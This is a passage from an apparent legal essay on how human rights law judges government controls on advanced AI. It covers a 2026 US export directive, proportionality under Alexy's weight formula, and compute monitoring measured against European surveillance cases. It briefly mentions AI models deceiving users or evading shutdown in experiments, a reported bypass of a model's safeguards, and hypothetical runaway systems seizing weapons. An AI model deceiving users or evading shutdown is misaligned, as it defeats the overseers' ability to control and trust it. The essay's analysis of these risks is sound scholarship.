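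Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction, who would decide, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (letter reproduced in Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

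Kessler also referred to an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary such a review can be after what happened to Anthropic. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request backed by an unspoken threat may restrict a company as much as an order, and it is harder to challenge because there may be no legal document to bring before a judge.

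Even a formal order is hard to challenge. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public consultation and judicial review. Challengers are left to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or breached the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, brought such a case on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company mainly argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

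On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored access the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these obligations or circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore accepted continuing duties through a private negotiation rather than under a law of general application.

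No court or treaty body has tested the directive against the ICCPR. If the Human Rights Committee applied article 19 to users' access to the models, the directive would probably fail the legality test. The statute might barely support it, but the government's own published advice suggested that it did not, nobody outside the government knew the criteria, and judicial review was weak.

A better law could still allow quick action. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory process in which the government bears the burden of proof and no restriction lasts without an independently validated finding and a written decision. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review the result. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and based in statute. For urgent dangers, the law could allow an order lasting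 a few days while the evaluators did their work.

### Which permitted aim fits which danger

Governments cite national security more readily than any other aim for AI controls. Siracusa principle 29 limits this aim to measures that protect a nation's existence, territory or political independence "against force or threat of force". Principle 30 excludes merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order.

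An attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped design could easily meet this definition, whether the attackers were soldiers or terrorists. A cyberattack is less certain to meet it. Many international lawyers count a cyber operation as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, so shutting down a country's power grid in winter might qualify, but stealing from its banks probably would not.

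An accidental loss of control fits principle 29 worst, because it may not involve anyone making a threat. A government could argue that an AI system that seized weapons or sabotaged hospitals would itself be using force, since the principle does not specify whose force counts. But the experts who met in 1984 were thinking of armies and insurgents, and it would be risky to base a whole regulatory scheme on the idea that software can threaten a nation in the same sense.

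Public safety is a more natural fit. Principle 33 defines it as protection against danger to people's safety, life or physical integrity, or against serious damage to their property, and the danger need not come from an attacker. A government can rely on this aim under the ECHR, but not when it restricts expression under the ICCPR, which does not permit restrictions on expression for public safety.

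The best alternative under the ICCPR for a restriction on publishing model weights or research is "the rights of others". The UN Human Rights Committee reads "rights" to include human rights generally, and "others" to include people as members of a community. That reading easily covers the right to life of everyone a runaway system might kill. Public order is another possibility, since principle 22 defines it as the rules that ensure the functioning of society. Public health is a good fit for restrictions aimed at biological weapons, but principle 25 requires measures "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury" or at caring for the sick and injured.

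| Danger | Expression under the ICCPR | Privacy and expression under the ECHR | Science under the economic and social covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided biological attack | National security; public health; rights of others | National security; public safety; preventing crime | General welfare |
| Large cyberattack | National security if it amounts to force; otherwise public order or rights of others | Public safety; preventing crime; often national security | General welfare |
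| Accidental loss of control | Rights of others; public order | Public safety; rights of others | General welfare |
| Losing a commercial lead to another country | None | Economic well-being, for privacy only | Possibly general welfare |

These pairings are analogies, since no court has ruled on them. The table omits privacy under the ICCPR because article 17 does not list legitimate aims.

The Siracusa definition of national security is not binding, and the European Court has avoided defining the term, though it does limit what the term can cover. In *C.G. and Others v. Bulgaria* (2008), Bulgaria deported a man as a threat to national security when the only allegation against him was drug trafficking. The Court thought this stretched the term beyond its natural meaning, however serious the crime.

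A government that chooses the wrong aim makes the rest of its case harder, because the Human Rights Committee requires a restriction to relate directly to the specific need the state invokes. If a government defends a rule against losing control of AI systems on national security grounds, it may be unable to say who is threatening the nation. It could instead invoke the right to life and rely on the evidence it has about how these systems behave.

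### Pretext and industrial rivalry

Article 18 of the ECHR prohibits a government from citing a permitted aim for a restriction while pursuing a different one, and Siracusa principle 6 applies the same rule to the ICCPR. Under principle 31, a state may not use national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits, and may invoke it only where adequate safeguards and remedies exist. Principle 34 sets similar conditions for public safety. Under principle 32, a state responsible for systematic human rights violations may not invoke national security to suppress opposition to those violations.

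Motives are often mixed, and the European Court addressed this in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). The Georgian authorities had detained a former prime minister on corruption charges, which the Court accepted as a legitimate reason. Months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night so the chief prosecutor could question him about the death of an earlier prime minister and the finances of a former president. By nine votes to eight, the Court found a violation of article 18. It held that a hidden purpose breaches the article if it predominates over the permitted one, and that judges may infer the hidden purpose from circumstantial evidence.

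A state can also breach article 18 by restricting rights for commercial reasons. In *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), prosecutors jailed the owner of a media group and dropped the charges after he agreed to sell it to Gazprom, a state-controlled company. The Court held that a state may not use detention as part of a commercial bargaining strategy. The evidence was unusually good because a minister had endorsed the agreement that linked the sale to the charges. In 2011, the Court rejected the oil company Yukos's article 18 claim because it found too little proof that Russia had used tax proceedings to destroy the company.

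Suppose a government bans the release of foreign AI models above some level of capability in the name of public safety, but lets a domestic company sell an equally capable one. The exemption would be strong evidence that industrial rivalry motivated the ban. A rule that applied to every company and happened to benefit domestic ones would probably pass the legitimate aim test, as long as its main purpose was safety.

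A government might instead admit the rivalry and argue that leadership in AI is a matter of national security. When the rule restricts expression, this argument conflicts with the general comment, in which the UN Human Rights Committee finds it generally inappropriate for security laws to cover information about the commercial sector, banking or scientific progress. A rule keeping ordinary AI research secret to stop foreign companies from catching up would be hard to defend. The government would have a better case for keeping research secret if it had a specific military use, because the government could then point to a threat of force.

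The June directive also raised suspicions of pretext. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. EFF, the digital rights group, called the designation retaliation and the export controls an escalation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar ones to models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several less capable models could find the software flaws that had prompted the directive. In August a federal court in California held that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld another.

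There is also decent evidence that the government was worried about security. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious wish to harm it, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back its own model. A court applying *Merabishvili* to this record would probably not find that the wish to punish Anthropic predominated, though internal messages between officials could change that.

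## Necessity and proportionality when the danger is uncertain

A government that has a clear law and a permitted aim must still show that its AI control is necessary and proportionate. The *Sunday Times* won its case at this stage, and the companies in *Bernh Larsen* lost theirs. This is probably the hardest stage for AI controls, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much a given control would reduce the risk.

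### From a pressing need to the final weighing

The European Court of Human Rights explained what "necessary" means in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The police seized hundreds of copies, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the copies destroyed. The European Court read "necessary" as less strict than "indispensable" but stricter than words such as "useful", "reasonable" and "desirable". It held that the word implies a pressing social need, that the state's reasons must be "relevant and sufficient", and that any restriction must be proportionate to its aim.

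Handyside lost, although he had pointed out that the book circulated freely in most Council of Europe states. The Court replied that the Convention permits restrictions without requiring them, and that views on morals differ from place to place. On that reasoning, a state that banned a class of AI models would not lose just because its neighbours allowed them. The Court also considered milder measures. It thought selling the book only to adults would have made little sense, since it was meant for teenagers. The authorities had not acted against a revised edition, which suggested to the Court that they had gone no further than they needed to.

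A restriction must also be suitable to its aim. The EU's training threshold becomes less suitable as it ages, because it misses a growing number of dangerous models. It also covers more harmless models, which is a separate problem because a narrower rule might protect the public just as well.

The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on expression requires restrictions to be "the least intrusive instrument" that could achieve their protective purpose. How many restrictions this rules out depends on how the government describes that purpose. If the stated purpose is the lowest possible risk of an AI catastrophe, a stricter rule will nearly always achieve it better than a milder one, so the requirement rules out almost nothing.

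Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, suggests a way around this problem. The essay is about states' own use of AI, such as police facial recognition in crowds, so it applies to restrictions on AI only by analogy. Murray wants the state to define its objective narrowly before it acts, because "preventing crime" describes nearly everything the police do. The state should then explain why the objective matters, how it will use the tool and why existing methods are not enough, and keep a record of its reasoning. "Preventing an AI catastrophe" is also too broad. "Stopping the release of models that can guide an amateur through making a listed pathogen" is specific enough for a court to compare ways of achieving it. One alternative to a ban is a duty to assess risks before release, which the Global Network Initiative thinks usually serves a legitimate purpose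 and leaves developers some flexibility. A government that wants a ban should expect a court to ask why such assessments would not be enough.

### The margin of appreciation

In *Handyside*, the Court justified the margin of appreciation by reasoning that national authorities know their own societies better than an international judge does. The doctrine dates from a 1950s Greek complaint about British emergency measures in Cyprus, but *Handyside* became its leading statement for ordinary restrictions. The Court still makes the final ruling and reviews both the law and how officials applied it.

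The margin of appreciation tends to widen when European states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it, especially on sensitive moral questions. It is also usually wide when a government must balance private interests against public ones, or one Convention right against another. It narrows when a measure affects something intimate or central to a person's life. States would probably get a wide margin to make companies report their computing use, but a narrower one to ban the publication of research, since the *Handyside* judges described free expression as an essential foundation of a democratic society.

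In paragraph 36 of its general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression and reserves the assessment of necessity to itself. The European Court of Human Rights could therefore uphold a publication ban that the Committee would find unjustified. A researcher in a country that accepts both procedures might prefer the Committee for that reason, despite its weaker powers.

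### The evidence a state needs

Principle 10 of the Siracusa Principles, in the UN Economic and Social Council text, requires the state to assess necessity on "objective considerations". Test results and incident reports can meet that standard, but a minister's alarm or a poll showing public fear of AI does not. A survey of experts is good evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence of the danger itself. The Principles require an actual or imminent danger only for emergency measures, so a government with good evidence can act under Principle 10 before the harm is close.

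Paragraph 35 of the general comment is stricter, though it applies only to restrictions on expression. It requires a specific threat and a "direct and immediate connection". The Committee sets no minimum probability, but it expects the state to explain how a particular publication would lead to a particular harm.

Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide untrained people through the hardest steps of growing a dangerous virus. A government that bans the release of the model's weights can explain how publishing them could lead to harm. It would find it much harder to justify banning a paper on efficient training methods, even if it sincerely believed that faster progress makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI. Many other people would have to make their own decisions before the paper contributed to any harm.

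The general comment does not define "immediate". A delay of several years between publication and misuse would count heavily against the state if the word refers to time, but much less if it refers to the number of steps between the two. Counting steps makes more sense for model weights. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so a state that waits until misuse is close may have lost its only chance to prevent it. But the Committee has good reasons to be strict, because much of the general comment concerns governments that silence journalists and critics, and such governments have usually been able to cite a threat as justification.

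### Compulsory vaccination and expert consensus

The European Court accepted a preventive measure on much more general evidence in *Vavřička and Others v. Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law required parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. The authorities fined Pavel Vavřička for refusing to have his teenage children vaccinated, and preschools excluded the unvaccinated children of other families. The government did not have to show that any of these children was infectious. To find a pressing social need, the Court relied on the Czech medical authorities' view that vaccination should stay compulsory because rates might fall if it were only recommended.

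The government won by sixteen votes to one. Verfassungsblog's *Is Compulsory Vaccination Compulsory?* (2021) called the clear result welcome but said the Court should have given stronger and more coherent reasons for what was really a decision about values. Strasbourg Observers (2021) noted that consensus mattered in two ways. European states did not agree that vaccination should be compulsory, which widened the margin of appreciation, but governments and scientists did agree that vaccines were necessary, effective and safe.

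The vaccination duty was also fairly mild. Officials could not vaccinate anyone by force, they could fine a parent only once, and an excluded child could still start primary school. The law allowed exemptions on medical grounds and sometimes for reasons of conscience. The government told the Court that five or six of the roughly 100,000 children vaccinated each year suffered serious and possibly lifelong harm. The Court thought it proportionate to ask families to accept this remote risk for the sake of children who could not be vaccinated. It added that the "notional availability of less intrusive means" did not change its conclusion. This approach is less strict than the general comment's.

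*Vavřička* is consistent with paragraph 35 because the case concerned private life under the ECHR, while paragraph 35 concerns expression under the ICCPR. A duty to report computing use is closer to the vaccination duty in *Vavřička*, since it applies to everyone in a category and places a fairly small burden on each. A ban on publishing a named researcher's paper is closer to the cases that paragraph 35 covers.

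### When AI experts disagree

The Czech government could show that the diseases were dangerous, the vaccines worked and serious side effects were rare. No government could currently show the equivalent of all three for a ban on advanced AI models. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states must act against the possibility of human extinction, but they accept that scientists have no consensus on whether AI poses that threat. They report that most experts who warn of it consider the probability unclear and do not claim it is high. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

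Druzin and colleagues base their case on a general agreement that the risk is not zero. That may be enough to support a separate duty of precaution, but it is weak evidence of necessity. Very few dangers have zero probability, so a test that required only a nonzero risk would let a government restrict almost anything.

Expert dissent does not by itself defeat a restriction. In *Vavřička*, the applicants disputed the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and an intervening group linked vaccines to autism, but the Court relied on established expert bodies. A government defending an AI control would find it harder to rely on such bodies, because well-known researchers disagree about the risk of extinction and no body has the authority on AI that the World Health Organization has on vaccines.

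At the European Court of Human Rights, disagreement among European states about AI risk strengthens a government's case by widening its margin of appreciation, while disagreement among scientists weakens it by making the government's reasons look less sufficient. A court could easily confuse the two and defer to a government because "there is no consensus", when it is scientists who disagree about the facts.

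Identifying exactly what experts disagree about would also help. Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and others can repeat the test. They can also observe a model deceiving its users or evading a shutdown in an experiment, but inferring a loss of human control over AI in general requires several more assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about those assumptions. A government may therefore have good evidence for restricting one model and poor evidence for pausing the development of all large ones, although both measures respond to "AI risk".

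How a government gathers expert advice could also matter. The Czech immunisation commission published the minutes of its meetings, and the Court found the applicants' allegations of pharmaceutical influence unproven. Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem for AI, because many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. These companies might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A government would have a stronger case if its advisers had no financial stake and published their reasoning, including any dissent.

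### Alexy's weight formula

Courts rarely explain how they weigh a right against a danger. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that they can do it in an orderly way. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expressed the weighing as a fraction, with the restricted right on top, so that a result above 1 means that the restriction fails. Turning the fraction over leaves the verdicts unchanged and makes the result easier to read as the strength of the government's case:

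W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The terms numbered 1 concern the interest the state wants to protect, such as human life, and those numbered 2 concern the right it restricts.

- I is intensity. I₂ measures how severely the restriction affects the right, and I₁ measures how severely the protected interest would suffer without the restriction. A light effect scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
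- W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning the importance of each interest regardless of the facts of the case. They use the same scale, and they cancel out if they are equal.
- R is the reliability of the premises, meaning how well the evidence supports the claims made on that side. Reliable premises score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and premises that are merely "not evidently false" 1/4.

W on its own is the result. In this version, the restriction is proportionate if W is above 1 and disproportionate if it is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

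Alexy takes his examples from the German Federal Constitutional Court. The court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, and the health risks of smoking as serious. Dividing 4 for the serious risks by 1 for the light interference gives 4, and the court called the outcome obvious. When it upheld the ban on cannabis, the court accepted that the evidence was uncertain and asked only whether the legislature's assumptions were "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the numerator could not exceed 4 × 1/2, or 2. Alexy concludes that the court must have regarded the ban as a moderate interference at most.

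Alexy's reasoning is somewhat circular because he infers how severe the ban was from the court's decision to uphold it, and anyone could do the same for a decision they thought was wrong. The formula is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a decision than for showing that the decision is right. Neither the European Court nor the Human Rights Committee calculates its decisions in this way.

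### Scoring an AI catastrophe

Suppose a government wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, which scores 4 for intensity, and the abstract weights are equal. The restriction's effect on rights is certain, so R₂ is 1. Suppose also that a duty to report computing use is a light interference, a temporary pause in development a moderate one, and a ban on publishing research a serious one. A long pause could easily count as serious too.

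| Reliability of the government's premises | Reporting duty (1) | Pause (2) | Publication ban (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Plausible (1/2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reliable (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

On the weakest evidence, balancing produces a tie for the reporting duty, so the legislature may choose to impose it, but the pause and the publication ban both fail. On plausible evidence, the reporting duty clearly passes and the pause reaches a tie, so the legislature may choose the pause as well. The publication ban reaches a tie only on reliable evidence. This follows what Alexy calls the epistemic law of balancing, which holds that the more severe the interference, the more certain its premises must be.

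The premises concern the control as well as the danger. In the cannabis case, the uncertain assumption was that a ban was necessary to protect public health. A government that claims a reliability of 1/2 for the premises behind an AI pause therefore needs plausible evidence both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the pause would make one less likely.

The assumption that abstract weights are equal can be challenged. Alexy gives the right to life more abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one pleases. The UN Economic and Social Council text also supports giving life some priority, since principle 58 lists the right to life among those that states cannot suspend even in an emergency, while they may suspend freedom of expression. If life scores 4 and expression 2, every figure in the table doubles. The pause is tied even on the weakest evidence, and a publication ban based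 on reliable evidence passes. Scholars still dispute where such weights come from. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre denies that they are mere intuition and defends them as a ranking of principles that facts can override.

A later change to the formula weakens the government's case. Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, divided reliability into an empirical part and a normative part and multiplied the two. A normative premise might be that a state may count the lives of people who do not exist yet. If both parts are merely not evidently false, their combined reliability is 1/16, and the case for preventing the catastrophe falls from 4 to 1/4. Even a reporting duty would then fail. Alexy thinks even the strongest reasons should have almost no force when the evidence is this poor. But a government could avoid most of the loss by counting only people already alive, a premise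 hardly anyone would doubt.

The result also depends on how many steps the scale has. Alexy allows a finer, nine-step scale that doubles from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. If extinction scores 256, the pause scores 16 (the middle of the moderate range) and the reliability stays at 1/4, the result is 4. The pause now passes easily, though it failed on the shorter scale on the same facts. It would fail again if the reliability scale were also extended to nine steps, down to 1/256.

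*On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to an article by Niels Petersen, discusses the underlying issue of whether Alexy's scale is ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal scale only ranks things, while a cardinal scale also measures how far apart they are. Judges can probably rank a publication ban as more severe than a reporting duty, but it is doubtful that they can say it is four times as severe. Alexy admits that the numbers are an illustration and that legal reasoning is only analogous to a fraction. Read that way, the table supports the general rule that stronger measures need stronger evidence, but it cannot establish that a particular pause is lawful.

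### The contrast with expected value

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe reason by expected value, multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 8 million expected deaths. If people accept that figure, it outweighs the harm from almost any restriction on what companies may build or researchers may publish.

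*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but still calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. *Exceeding Expectations* notes that even hardened utilitarians may find this troubling. It proposes a different decision rule, which it argues handles tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs better.

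Economists get similar results without counting that many future people. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The share is especially large if AI would make the economy grow quickly and the planner gives nearly as much weight to the future as to the present.

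| | Alexy's three-step scale | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that kills a million people | 4, the maximum | A million deaths × the probability |
| Human extinction | 4, the maximum | At least 8 billion deaths × the probability |
| Very weak evidence | Reduces the weight to a quarter | Reduces the weight only if it lowers the probability |
| The most severe restriction possible | Tied at best if the abstract weights are equal | Justified if the expected deaths are high enough |

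The cap on Alexy's scale is a defect. A serious threat to public health already scores 4, so human extinction can score no higher. The result in the last row of the earlier table is even odder. If a government knew for certain that publishing a paper would kill everyone, the case for a severe publication ban would only tie with the case against it, and the legislature could allow publication. Giving life a higher abstract weight would fix that example, but extinction would still count the same as a much smaller disaster.

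Reliability is also a poor substitute for probability. Astronomers might know reliably that an asteroid has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a city. Their premises would score 1, and the only obvious way for the formula to reflect the low probability is through a lower score for the harm. At the bottom of the scale, a danger keeps a quarter of its weight whether its true probability is one in ten or one in a million, as long as the claim is not evidently false.

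Expected value avoids both problems, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of extinction is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the expected deaths fall from 8 million to 8,000, and no experiment can currently show which estimate is closer. A single control should also be judged by how much it reduces the risk, not by the total risk. A reporting duty that removed a hundredth of a 0.1% risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is still an enormous benefit relative to the small burden of reporting, but the hundredth is also a guess.

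Restrictions can also increase the risk of catastrophe. A pause might hold back careful developers while careless ones continue, or delay AI systems that could help defend against a pandemic. A government with the power to inspect every computer might use that power to make itself impossible to remove. An honest calculation has to include these possibilities. It then has vast numbers on both sides, so the answer depends on tiny differences between guesses.

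The more serious legal objection is that an uncapped sum leaves rights with no independent force. If 8 million expected deaths justify a reporting duty, they also justify secretly searching researchers' homes or imprisoning people who might publish a dangerous idea, as long as this slightly reduces the risk. Officials would need only a sincere belief in a small probability, which the person in prison would have no way to disprove.

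Courts can take the size of the danger seriously without adopting expected value as their test. A possible catastrophe is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a light measure, particularly one that would produce better evidence, as reporting and testing do, but a much weaker reason to accept it for a severe measure. A government that started with reporting duties and used the results to decide whether it needed a pause could also more easily show that it had tried something milder first. But this takes time, and a government that expects AI to become uncontrollable within a year may not think it has enough.

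### Critics of balancing, and the essence of a right

Some lawyers object to weighing rights at all. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, critics think that balancing produces either too little commitment or too much. Those who see too little worry that a right gives weak protection if a judge can outweigh it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, argued that judges weigh rights arbitrarily or out of habit because no rational standards exist for doing so. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, examines how much power the method gives judges, who both identify the principles in a case and decide how much each one weighs. Riehm objects that the way Alexy built the number scale is opaque.

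Alexy replies that judges must give reasons for their scores and that others can criticise those reasons. His example is a German case about *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It judged that "born murderer", in its satirical context, did the officer moderate harm at most, but that "cripple" was seriously humiliating, so it allowed damages only for the second insult.

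This reply works less well for AI catastrophe. German judges can recognise a humiliating insult because they share a language and a culture. They have no comparable experience of losing control of an AI system, so their score for reliability would depend heavily on which experts they believed. Balancing can still be useful, but this dependence is a good reason for judges to explain their choice of experts at least as carefully as their choice of numbers.

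The complaint about too much commitment is that constitutional judges end up reviewing nearly every political decision if every right calls for as much protection as possible. Alexy quotes the constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who feared a shift of power from parliaments to constitutional courts. Alexy answers in part that democracy is itself a principle, which requires an elected legislature to make as many of the important decisions as possible. That supports leaving close cases on AI to a parliament, but gives much less support to a minister who acts alone by letter.

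Human rights law also sets a limit that does not depend on the weighing. Under Siracusa principle 2, a state may not interpret a limitation "so as to jeopardize the essence of the right concerned". The UN Human Rights Committee also says that a restriction must not put the right itself in jeopardy and must remain the exception to freedom. Alexy comes close to this limit by arguing that, as an interference becomes extreme, the strength of the reasons needed to justify it grows so quickly that hardly any reason is enough.

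Most AI controls now under discussion would not come close to impairing the essence of a right. A researcher who may not release one model's weights can still describe the model, criticise the ban and publish other work. A law that required official permission for every paper on machine learning would be different, because it would make restriction the norm rather than the exception. A law that let officials continuously inspect the contents of every home computer would have much the same effect on privacy.

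A government would need extraordinary evidence to show that only abolishing free expression could save humanity, and it would be taking away the freedom people need to check that evidence. Someone convinced that extinction is likely may still find it absurd to protect the essence of free expression, and it would be absurd if the choice were really between that and human survival.

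## Compute monitoring under the European surveillance cases

The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on any form of compute monitoring, whether a duty to report computing use or an inspection of a developer's chips. However, it has decided cases on phone taps, intercepted emails and stored phone records for almost fifty years, and a European government that monitored compute for signs of danger would have to defend the practice under those cases.

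### What governments monitor now

The technical discussion largely began with *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Shavit proposed a way for governments to confirm, without seeing the developer's data or model, that nobody had used a large stock of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that no one could build a hidden stock. The design excluded consumer devices.

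Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips in the stock, and each of those chips kept a trace of it, a sample of 300 would catch the run about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing it after checking n chips is about 0.99ⁿ. A government that can get enough assurance from a sample will find it hard to show a legal need for everyone's records.

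Few of these measures are law.

| Measure | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | EU AI Act, article 52: providers notify the European Commission of models above the threshold | Law |
| Reports of large training runs | US executive order of October 2023: reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | US Commerce Department rule on foreign customers, January 2024 | Proposed |
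| Identity checks by cloud providers | California's SB 1047, for customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Chip location checks | Chip Security Act, US Congress, May 2025 | Bill |
| On-chip records | Shavit's snapshots | Design |
| Inspections | EU AI Act, articles 91 and 92: the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Law |
| Inspections | Officials reading chip records inside data centres | Design |

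The EU's notification duty is light. A provider must give notice within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ only to decide which developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and does not require them to report each training run.

Location checks estimate how far a chip is from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is doing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional software for such checks.

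American bills have mostly concerned who may buy chips. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from June, included several bills on chip exports, all of which had only been introduced. The only enacted law on the list concerned sexual images published without consent. The US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), whose full title refers to "oversight of verified exports", went to the Senate banking committee on 30 April.

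### Surveillance of suspects, from *Klass* to *Szabó*

A 1968 German law let the security services open letters and listen to telephone calls, sometimes without ever telling the people concerned. Five German lawyers challenged it in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). They could not show that anyone had tapped their phones, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted the case because a secret power would otherwise be almost impossible to contest. The Court found no violation, because officials needed factual grounds for suspicion and a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised them. It would have preferred supervision by judges but thought this was enough. In a later case the Court repeated the *Klass* standard that secret surveillance is tolerable "only in so far as strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions".

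*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned a broader method, in which German intelligence scanned international calls for catchwords linked to dangers such as terrorism and arms trafficking. Gabriele Weber, a journalist living in Uruguay, and César Saravia, who took messages for her, complained that this could expose her work. The Court rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Lawyers remember the decision for its list of six matters the law must specify: the offences that justify interception, the categories of people affected, a time limit, the handling of the data, precautions when sharing it, and when to erase it. The Court had developed the list for taps on individual suspects and applied it to mass scanning with little adjustment.

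The Court was much stricter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, the editor of an aviation magazine, had sued three mobile phone companies for installing interception equipment. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, the judges ruled unanimously against Russia and again accepted that the mere existence of secret surveillance can make someone a victim under certain conditions.

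Compute monitoring could easily repeat several of the faults that the European Court of Human Rights found in the Russian system. Russian officials could intercept calls after learning of events that endangered the country's "national, military, economic or ecological security", and no law defined these terms. The Court accepted that governments cannot list every threat in advance, but it objected to letting officials decide on their own what counted as a threat. A power to collect data "for AI safety" would have the same weakness.

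The phone companies also had to give the security services direct access to all calls, so officials never needed to show the companies a court order. The rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so no supervisor could discover an unlawful one. Judges had to approve interceptions in theory, but they often saw no supporting evidence, and some of their orders covered every telephone in the area of a crime. A chip that reported directly to a government agency would bypass the cloud provider, much as the security services' access bypassed the phone companies.

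Russia had treated the equipment's specifications as merely technical and had not published them in a generally accessible official source. The Court thought the public should be able to read them because they affected users' privacy. The same reasoning would apply to the specifications for on-chip records and location checks, even if they also seem merely technical.

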